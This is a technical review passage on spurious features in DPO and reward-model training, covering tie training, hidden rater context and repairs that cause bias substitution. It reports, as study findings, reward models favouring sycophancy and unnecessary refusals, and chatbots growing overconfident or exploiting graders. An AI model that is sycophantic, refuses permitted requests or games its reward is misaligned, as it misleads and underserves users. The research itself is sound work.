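*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that DPO and reward model training will generally put weight on spurious features even with unlimited data. The analysis describes each response by a list of features and assumes that the model's score is their weighted sum.

For each pair, take the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's. Let μ be the average of these differences and Σ the matrix of their average products. Training changes the weights by an amount $\tilde\theta$ from those of the reference model. While the differences in score remain small, the logistic function is nearly a straight line, and training stops changing the weights when

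$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

With one core feature c and one spurious feature s, both scaled so that their average squared difference is one, let ρ be the average product of the two differences. The spurious weight is then

$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}$$

Moya and colleagues interpret these terms as two ways a model can learn a spurious feature. The term with $\mu_s$ is "mean spurious bias", where preferred responses have more of the feature on average. The term with $\rho\,\mu_c$ is "correlation leakage", where the feature varies together with a core feature and takes on some of its weight. Their theorem states that if either $\mu_s$ or ρ is not zero, the spurious weight is "generically" not zero. More data from the same source would only make the estimates of μ and Σ more accurate. It therefore cannot remove all of the error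 that results if the spurious correlation changes after training.

### When the two terms cancel

The word "generically" excludes the case many readers would consider most natural. Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and respond only to the core feature, which the reward model measures exactly. Preferred responses then have more of the spurious feature only because it accompanies the core feature. If the average difference in s is proportional to the difference in c, then $\mu_s = \rho\,\mu_c$. For example, if $\mu_c$ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, then $\mu_s$ = 0.2, and the spurious weight is zero even though both of the theorem's conditions hold.

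The cancellation holds without the straight-line approximation. The logistic loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the raters', and a model given the exact value of the core feature can match them with no weight on the spurious one. As long as the two features sometimes vary separately, more data would bring the spurious weight closer to zero.

Moya and colleagues define "generically" as everywhere outside a set of cases with zero volume, treating μ and Σ as quantities that can vary freely. Raters who respond only to core features tie μ and Σ together, which puts the data inside the excluded set. The proof acknowledges that the weight can be zero through "exact cancellation", but it doesn't mention that this is what unbiased Bradley-Terry raters would produce. The theorem needs some departure from that ideal, and most of the paper's experiments contain one:

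| Experiment | Departure from the ideal case |
|---|---|
| Linear model without simulated raters | the researchers set the average spurious difference directly |
| Linear model with raters who use both kinds of feature | the raters are biased |
| Small neural network | the core features are quality plus noise |
| Choice between hotels | labels always follow true quality, without the randomness of the Bradley-Terry model, and the spurious correlation is 0.99 |
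| Reward model for five items | the spurious feature always changes together with one core feature |

In one experiment close to the ideal case, the simulated raters used only core features, and the linear model saw those features exactly. The spurious weights rose early in training, then slowly fell, but ended above the values the equation predicts. The researchers attribute this gap to scores that had grown too large for the approximation. The weights may also still have been falling toward zero.

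The spurious weight is expected to rise before it falls, because the first training step increases every weight in proportion to μ and only later steps separate the two features. In the two-feature version with ρ = 0.5, the spurious weight peaks at 31% of the core weight. With ρ = 0.99 it peaks at 95%, and each halving after that takes about 26 times as long as the rise. Developers usually stop training long before this process finishes, so a spurious weight can persist in practice even where more data and more training would eventually remove it.

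Unlimited data also wouldn't help if the developer restricted the size of the weights. When two features nearly always agree, giving each a weight of 0.5 produces almost the same scores as giving one of them a weight of 1, but the sum of the squared weights is half as large. A penalty on large weights therefore favours splitting the weight between them.

The claim about data thus holds for biased raters and for models with a blurred view of quality, which together probably describe most real preference data, but it does not hold for preference learning in general. The neural network experiment supports the claim in the blurred case. When the spurious correlation was reversed, the network's accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

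### Choosing between hotels

In their experiment with a language model, Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on 5,000 pairs of descriptions of invented hotels, always labelling the hotel with the higher true utility as preferred. Utility depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities that suited the traveller. Seven other attributes, including building age, lobby size and street number, had no effect on utility but correlated almost perfectly with it.

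They then tested the model on new pairs in which the correlation between the seven attributes and utility was unchanged, absent or reversed. The second and third rows of the table add "tie training", the method described in the next part, in which 30% of the training pairs are equally good hotels with random labels. In "contrasting" ties, one hotel has the best values of the seven attributes and the other has the worst, while in "ordinary" ties those attributes still follow utility.

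| Training | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| DPO with ordinary ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| DPO with contrasting ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The drop from 92.3% to 64.2% shows that ordinary DPO relied on the seven attributes. It doesn't rule out that more data would have helped, because the paper doesn't report results for the language model with larger training sets. A correlation of 0.99 also leaves few pairs from which the model could learn which attributes matter.

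Some of the attributes are spurious only because the experiment's design makes them so. Most travellers would care whether a hotel had been renovated recently, and Llama may have learned this from ordinary text. Part of its reliance on renovation dates could come from pretraining, which the theory does not cover because it describes only how later training changes the weights.

### Training on ties

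Tie training adds pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in spurious features. The developer picks the "preferred" response in each pair at random and trains with the ordinary DPO loss. If the model scores one response m points above the other, where m is the difference that enters the logistic function, the average loss over the two possible labels is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\ln\sigma(m) + \ln\sigma(-m)\big]$$

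The expected loss is lowest when the score difference m is 0, where it equals 0.69, and it rises to 1.13 when the scores differ by two points. Since the two responses are equally good, the model can reduce the loss only by giving less weight to their other differences. Random labels are useful here because they train the model to treat these differences as not predicting the choice.

Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ the variance of the spurious differences in those pairs, and τ their variance in the ties. Moya and colleagues show that, in a simplified case, ties reduce the size of the spurious weights to at most this fraction:

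$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\tau}$$

With 30% ties, the limit is 70% of the original size if the ties vary as much as ordinary pairs, and 32% if they have five times the variance. The result also assumes that adding ties does not strengthen the forces behind the spurious weights. In the hotel experiment, the first 10% of ties raised accuracy on reversed pairs by 11.4 points, about half of the total gain.

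Contrasting ties did not make the model ignore the seven attributes completely, since its accuracy was still about ten points lower when they were unrelated to utility. Reversing the attributes' relationship with utility did less harm than randomizing them, which is consistent with the model still giving them a small weight. When the attributes get steadily worse as utility rises, a small weight on them narrows the gaps between hotels without changing their order, whereas random attributes can reverse a close comparison.

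When a model's measure of quality is noisy, ties made by editing answers can reduce its reliance on length relative to quality, even where ties found in existing data do not. In the regression example, the weights were 0.43 on measured quality and 0.29 on length. Suppose the developer adds an equal number of pairs that happen to have the same true quality but are otherwise ordinary. The weights fall to 0.30 and 0.20, so their ratio stays the same and the model ranks every pair of answers as before. Both weights fall because noise makes measured quality differ between the tied answers, just as their lengths differ. If the developer instead makes each tie by changing the length of one answer while leaving its measured quality alone, the weights become 0.47 and 0.13.

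### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties teach the model much more than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, calculated that a tie pushes the weights along its spurious difference d with a force of

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)\,d$$

A tie that the model already scores equally (m = 0) has no effect. The researchers tried two ways of picking the most useful ties. One estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's spurious reliance, which requires the gradient of every tie and an approximation of how the rest of the model would adjust. The other trains a model on ordinary pairs and keeps the ties with the largest difference in score. The researchers prove that, among rules that use only the scores, this one is the best on average if the ties' spurious differences follow a particular bell-shaped distribution.

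They tested these rules on hotels and on a second task in which the safer of two responses was always preferred and usually had more emojis. They made the hotel ties by replacing the preferred hotel's spurious attributes with another hotel's, and the emoji ties by deleting the emojis from the safe response. After training with 500 ties, the models had these accuracies on pairs with the correlation reversed:

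| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 ties chosen this way did better than 750 chosen at random. The simple rule also matched the more demanding one on hotels and beat it on emojis. In this version of the hotel task, each hotel's utility included a random amount that its description did not reveal, so the model could estimate quality only imperfectly, as in the regression example.

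The rule could be risky when it is uncertain whether the answers are really tied. If one answer in a supposed tie is much better, a good model will score the two far apart, and the rule will select the pair. For example, 50 of 1,000 candidate pairs might be false ties with a score difference of two points, while the differences in the true ties vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 50 pairs with the largest differences would then be almost exactly the false ties. Training on them with random labels would teach the model to ignore quality. The two experiments avoided this by changing only features known to be irrelevant.

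### Who decides that two answers are equally good?

For hotels, the researchers wrote the utility formula, so they could calculate which pairs were tied. For real answers, a rater has to judge which pairs are tied, and that rater may have the bias that the ties are supposed to remove. A rater who gives quality a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.5 will call two answers equal when one is two units longer and one unit worse. Training the model to score these answers equally pulls it toward the rater's own bias of half a point per unit of length.

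Ties from a more careful judge would help. If that judge gave length a weight of only 0.1, the ties would pull the reward model's weight on length toward 0.1. A modest number of carefully checked ties could partly correct a much larger set of hasty choices, but there would be no guarantee that the model would be less biased than the judge.

Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not specify how to construct ties. They suggest changing a known spurious attribute directly, rewriting answers along likely dimensions such as verbosity or formatting, or pairing answers to different prompts. They also show that near-ties work when the difference in quality is small compared with the spurious difference. Direct changes are the safest because, for example, deleting an emoji rarely alters the content. Rewriting is less reliable, since the longer versions that language models wrote for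 the audits described earlier sometimes contained new information. For sycophancy, removing agreement often changes the answer's claims, so the two versions may not be equally good.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues likewise start from an existing pool of ties and do not address how to construct reliable ones. They say that extending their method to natural preference data would require edits that preserve quality.

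### Raters who differ in ways nobody recorded

The discussion so far has assumed that all raters have the same preferences, apart from random mistakes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when choices depend on hidden context, which is information the reward model does not receive, such as the rater's goals or circumstances. They proved that ordinary preference learning then ranks responses by Borda count, which scores each response by how often it would be preferred to the alternatives.

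Consider three answers, A, B and C, with every pair compared equally often. Sixty percent of raters rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against the others | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The reward model puts B first, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. Without C in the dataset, it would put A first. The order of A and B depends on which other answers the developer happened to include, even though no rater made a mistake and the model fitted the data as well as a single score allows. B may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the developer didn't choose it and may not know about it.

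Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that raters may be applying different standards. In their experiments, the ranges revealed hidden context in a dataset that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Using the ranges also made chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

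If the developer has recorded the context, the reward model can take it into account. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use two such records: whether a rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness, and which Reddit community voted on an answer. With u for the context, their target is the preference averaged over contexts:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sum_u P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid u)\,P(u)$$

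This prevents one context from dominating just because it supplied most of the pairs of a certain kind. It requires knowing how people in each context would judge the same pair. But the training algorithm attaches randomly drawn contexts to each pair and keeps the original label, which gives the model little information about how judgements differ between contexts.

The method also assumes that the developer has recorded everything that affects both the texts and the choices. The developer cannot confirm this from the comparisons, because a rater's expertise, mood or patience may affect every choice without appearing in the data. Even if the assumption held, averaging over contexts would keep any bias that people in all of them share.

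### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even when raters are unbiased and all agree, their labels leave out some information. Preference pairs compare answers to the same prompt, so they show which answer is better but not whether either is good. They also cannot separate the effects of features that always change together.

Moya and colleagues include such a case in their five-item experiment. One core feature had a true weight of 0.1, and the spurious feature had a true weight of zero. In every ordinary pair, the two features changed by the same amount or not at all, so any two weights that add up to 0.1 fit those pairs equally well. Training that starts with both weights at zero will set each to 0.05, because both receive the same update at every step.

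A developer can fix this problem by collecting ordinary comparisons on pairs of answers in which one feature changes without the other. Raters can choose as they normally would, without identifying the spurious feature or certifying that two answers are equal. If they are unbiased, their choices on those pairs will reveal which feature they care about. However, such pairs are hard to find when good answers nearly always share the same style, and a developer who doesn't suspect the spurious feature has no reason to look for them.

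## Repairs to reward models and the biases that replace the old ones

Developers often notice a spurious feature only after a reward model has learned it. They can then edit the finished model, retrain it on changed preference data, or replace its single score with a sum of component scores that people can inspect. Each approach has reduced some of the biases it targeted. But spurious features tend to occur together, so when a reward model stops rewarding one, training may push the chatbot toward another.

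### Removing a direction from a finished model

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and an older one from the OpenAssistant project. It found five biases and tried to remove them with a simple edit.

| Bias | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Length | the older model favoured long answers to maths problems, while several newer ones penalised them | much smaller |
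| Confidence | accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer opened with a phrase of doubt | smaller in all five models |
| Answer order | scores depended on an option's place in a list, with deviations of 2% to 28% | smaller in three models |
| Sycophancy | models endorsed a user's wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of questions they could otherwise answer | no improvement without a cost, such as less agreement with correct suggestions |
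| Model style | scores correlated with how typical an answer was of a particular language model, by about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 | classed as resistant to the edit |

The penalty on long answers is probably a side effect of an earlier repair. Developers curated the newer models' training data to remove a bias toward long answers, and some of these models now score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

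The edit has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of answers that differ mainly in the feature, such as "The answer is 12" and the same answer after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".
2. Record the reward model's internal representation h of each answer, just before the last layer.
3. Subtract the average representation of one group from that of the other and scale the difference to length one. The result is a direction p, called a probe.
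4. For every new answer, remove the part of h that lies along p, then compute the score as usual.

In symbols, the last step is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

where α = 1 removes that part completely.

Whether the edit works depends on what p captures besides length. Suppose the representation has only two numbers, quality q and length l, and the score is q + 0.5l. If the long and short answers in step 1 differ only in length, p points along l and the edited score is q, as intended. If the long answers were also better, p might be (0.6, 0.8), and the edited score would be 0.4q − 0.3l. The edit would remove more than half the weight on quality and introduce a penalty on length.

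Fein and colleagues think sycophancy is hard to edit out for a similar reason. A good reward model should agree with a user who suggests the right answer, and the direction for agreement overlaps with signals the model needs.

Even for simple biases, the strength of the edit needs some tuning. An ideal reward model would favour a statement of high confidence only when the answer is correct. In one of the newer models, the full edit raised the correlation between the model's preference for confidence and the answer's correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, the full edit lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while an edit of half the strength left it at 0.35.

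Removing the three simple biases together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues tested only whether the loss was below five points, a lenient standard, since about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard. They also used the length edit in best-of-N selection with 64 answers per prompt. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose for four of the five reward models, and average accuracy on maths problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. For AlpacaEval they built a new probe from other AlpacaEval prompts instead of reusing the maths probe, so a developer may need a separate probe for each kind of text.

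### Changing the training data

Tie training and counterfactual rewriting both add pairs in which somebody has deliberately changed a feature. RRM, a 2025 method for training a "robust reward model", adds pairs without writing new text. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), it reuses responses written for other prompts and labels the new pairs by rule. A response written for another prompt is labelled worse than one written for the current prompt, however long or tidy it is. If both responses come from other prompts, the pair is labelled a tie because neither answers the question.

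The developer does not have to name the spurious feature, because any feature unrelated to the prompt is about equally common among the winners and losers of the new pairs. Lamparth and colleagues note that the method's guarantee depends on causal assumptions about preference data. The pairs with one matching response may also be too easy, because a reward model can solve them by checking whether the answer is on topic, and they then contribute almost nothing to the loss. The ties don't have this weakness, but they train the model on off-topic answers, and what it learns may not carry over to two relevant answers of different lengths.

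In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted the existing pairs. They defined the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in "easy" comparisons, the wrong answer does in "hard" ones, and the styles match in "normal" ones.

They first trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B in the ordinary way, then sampled many slightly different versions of its parameters that also fitted the training data. For each training pair z, they calculated

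$$\chi_z = -\,\text{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_z - L\big]$$

across these versions, where φ is the loss on one group of benchmark comparisons, $\ell_z$ is the loss on the pair and L is the average training loss. If the versions that fit a pair unusually well also do well on the hard comparisons, χ is negative, and giving the pair more weight should reduce the loss on those comparisons. Wang and colleagues then solved for the set of weights that should make the model worse on easy comparisons and better on hard ones, and trained a new model with those weights. When a weight came out negative, as it did for 5.3% of pairs, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses.

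The table shows accuracy before and after. The second version set separate targets for five kinds of prompt, such as chat and maths.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| New weights, one target for all prompts | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| New weights, a target for each kind of prompt | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

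Accuracy on the normal comparisons hardly changed, so the new models were no better at recognising correct answers when style gave no clue. They relied less on style, which helped on the hard comparisons and hurt on the easy ones. With the single target, the gain on hard comparisons was 36 points for chat but only 0.3 points for code.

The single target also had a serious side effect. On prompts that a chatbot should answer rather than refuse, accuracy on easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, Wang and colleagues could trace much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. The repair, which was aimed at elaborate style, had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. It had also swapped the labels of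 27% of them, which taught the model to favour unnecessary refusals. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 without losing the gain on hard comparisons.

Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips. The same weights worked about as well for smaller and larger Gemma 2 models, raising their scores on the hard comparisons by 16.0 and 13.6 points, but raised a Llama model's score by only 2.8 points. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is an independent test.

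### Building the reward from named parts

A developer who can see what a reward model rewards does not have to infer its biases from its behaviour. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built such a reward from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a document describing how they should behave. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into 329 rubric items, each describing one behaviour, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A language model scores a response on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum:

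$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

Here $s_k$ is the score on item k and $w_k$ is its weight. The experiments used the 89 items that varied enough to matter or that the researchers wanted to adjust. To set the initial weights, they had a language model rank candidate responses using the constitution as a guide, then fitted the weights to its rankings. They did this separately with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B.

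The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive with Gemma's rankings, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. It was near zero with Qwen's rankings and negative with GPT-OSS's. Gaebler and colleagues replaced the fitted weight with a penalty, selected the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt and fine-tuned the models on the selected responses. Whether the user claimed to like or dislike a text then had less effect on how all three models rated it. This also held for arguments, which the training had left out.

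They also tried constraining the weights so that no desirable behaviour could lower the reward and no undesirable one could raise it. This prevents a positive weight on an undesirable behaviour, but doesn't necessarily remove the underlying preference from the reward. If sycophantic answers rank higher in the data and the weight on sycophancy can't be positive, the best fit may put more weight on other items that accompany sycophancy, such as warmth.

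A rubric can also keep out a bias by having no item that expresses it. Gaebler and colleagues added gender bias to preference labels for job recommendations. Chatbots trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric has an item for whether a response treats people differently by gender but none for which gender benefits, so the reward could not easily learn to prefer stereotypical recommendations.

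The weights are reliable only if the scores are. Each language model graded the rubric items and ranked the responses, so its biases could affect both. Even a large penalty on sycophancy can favour the more sycophantic of two answers if the grader misjudges them. Gaebler and colleagues also selected from a fixed set of candidates, so the chatbots had little opportunity to produce answers that exploit the grader.

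### Why a repair can pass its own audit

Lamparth and colleagues argue that researchers usually test a repaired reward model on the wrong answers. Developers measure the reward model on an *audit distribution*, a collection of prompts and answers such as a benchmark. A repair that works there can still fail on the *policy-induced distribution*, which consists of the answers a chatbot produces after training on the reward.

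Their analysis covers any repair that reduces a score's dependence on one feature, and the standard example is subtraction. Let Φ be a list of measurable features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as length and expressed confidence, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward model's score. A regression on the audit data gives the weights that best predict the score from the features, and the repair subtracts the contribution of feature i:

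$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\,\tilde r], \qquad M_i(\tilde r) = \tilde r - g_i\,\phi_i$$

Running the same least-squares regression on the repaired scores gives a weight of exactly zero for feature i and leaves the other weights unchanged, because subtracting $g_i\phi_i$ from the scores subtracts $g_i$ from that weight alone. A developer who audits the repair this way on the same data will therefore always find that the bias is gone, whether or not the repair helps the chatbot.

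The weight may be wrong for answers unlike those in the audit data. Suppose a score rises by one point per 100 words up to 300 words and then stays flat. If every answer in the audit data has fewer than 300 words, the repair subtracts one point per 100 words and the audit finds no remaining dependence on length. But a 700-word answer now scores four points less than an equally good 300-word answer. The repaired score would strongly penalize a chatbot that usually writes long answers, and the audit would not reveal this.

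### A length penalty that raised confidence

Removing the reward for one feature can also change others. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution* and demonstrated it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They used one of the Skywork reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

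Here n is the number of tokens in the answer. They trained with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence as a sign of correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty left stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra tokens. At the strongest setting, a ten-token caveat lowers the score by 0.8 points, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower.

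The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can make this chatbot less accurate and more confident. It is weaker evidence that optimization pressure shifted from length to confidence and that this shift caused the loss of accuracy, because confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers also leave less room to work out a fact or mention a second possibility, which could hurt accuracy on open-ended questions but not on multiple choice.

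Lamparth and colleagues also chose the size of the penalty in advance instead of estimating how much the reward model relied on length. Fein and colleagues had described the same reward model as overcorrected on maths problems, where it favoured short answers, although its scores still rose with length on RewardBench 2. Part of the damage may therefore come from too large a penalty.

One small chatbot with one reward model cannot show how often substitution happens. Wang and colleagues' finding of refusals is independent evidence of a similar effect in a different model, though they measured it in the reward model rather than in a trained chatbot. Gaebler and colleagues found less interference, with harmfulness staying fairly stable when they changed the weight on political lean, but they also used weaker optimisation. Lamparth co-wrote both that study and the one by Fein and colleagues,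 so only the study by Wang and colleagues comes from a separate group.

Penalizing one feature also does not necessarily increase another that is correlated with it. In 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, responses that endorsed the user were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and prompt. This suggests that a length penalty could increase sycophancy, but the training experiment, which used a different measure of sycophancy, showed no statistically significant change.

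### One audit, four outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by what happens to the chatbot's answers after training.

| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| improves | successful repair | contaminated success |
| stays the same | no effect | neutral substitution |
| gets worse | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

They prove that no score calculated only from the audit data can always distinguish a successful repair from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in those data. The reason is that the outcome also depends on the chatbot before training. A simplified version of their proof uses a score that is a weighted sum of features, with features that follow a bell-shaped distribution in the original chatbot's answers. If the repair removes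 a weight g on length, the RLHF formula implies that the average of feature j after training changes by

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{g}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}(\phi_j, \text{length})$$

where the covariance is taken over the original chatbot's answers. Suppose g = 0.5, β = 1, every feature has a variance of one, and people value only quality. Four chatbots can then respond differently to the same repair:

| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
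|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | successful repair |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | contaminated success |
| +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | harmful substitution |
| +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | overcorrection |

The reward model, the repair and the audit data are the same in every row, so the audit score is too. A larger or more varied benchmark would not change this if it still contained none of the chatbot's own answers.

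Audits that only check rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. Since a repair usually changes the spread of scores, it can strengthen or weaken the reward model's influence on training without affecting ranking accuracy.

The theorem shows that all four outcomes are possible, but not how common each one is. It also relies on the audit data being separate from the original chatbot's answers. Those answers contain the correlations in the table, so a developer who audits on them could in principle calculate the result of training. In practice, training can make rare answers common, and a sample of ordinary size may contain too few of them for the calculation.

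### Testing the chatbot as well as the reward model

Lamparth and colleagues retested Huang and colleagues' length calibration on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers. For three of them, this bias was larger than the original one, whichever direction that had been. The length-adjusted win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others. Accuracy on maths problems fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. In the same kind of test, Fein and colleagues' method improved results for four of the five reward models.

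They also surveyed 30 published repairs and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the repair fully succeeded. In five, the chatbot's answers got worse in at least one setting. Twelve reported better answers but did not report what happened to other spurious features, and the remaining thirteen did not measure whether the quality of the answers changed.

The survey shows a gap in testing, not that all 30 repairs failed. Its standard is strict, because a repair counts as fully successful only if no other spurious feature changes. Correlated features will nearly always change slightly, and a developer would probably accept a small rise in confidence for much better answers. Lamparth and colleagues allow for this with a version of the classification that ignores changes too small to distinguish from noise.

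They recommend testing the repaired reward model in best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two original chatbots from different model families. Researchers should then report changes in correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, along with the usual benchmark scores and the spread of the rewards. These tests cost more than a benchmark of stored answers but much less than releasing a faulty chatbot.

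Lamparth and colleagues prove that this information is enough to classify a repair correctly. The proof is short because the tests measure the same quantities that define the four outcomes. It assumes that the developer can measure true quality, which is possible for trivia questions, but measuring the quality of advice or essays is the original problem. The developer also has to list the spurious features in advance, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that a clean result rules out substitution only among the features measured. For example, tests of length, confidence and sycophancy would not have detected ChatGPT's references to goblins.
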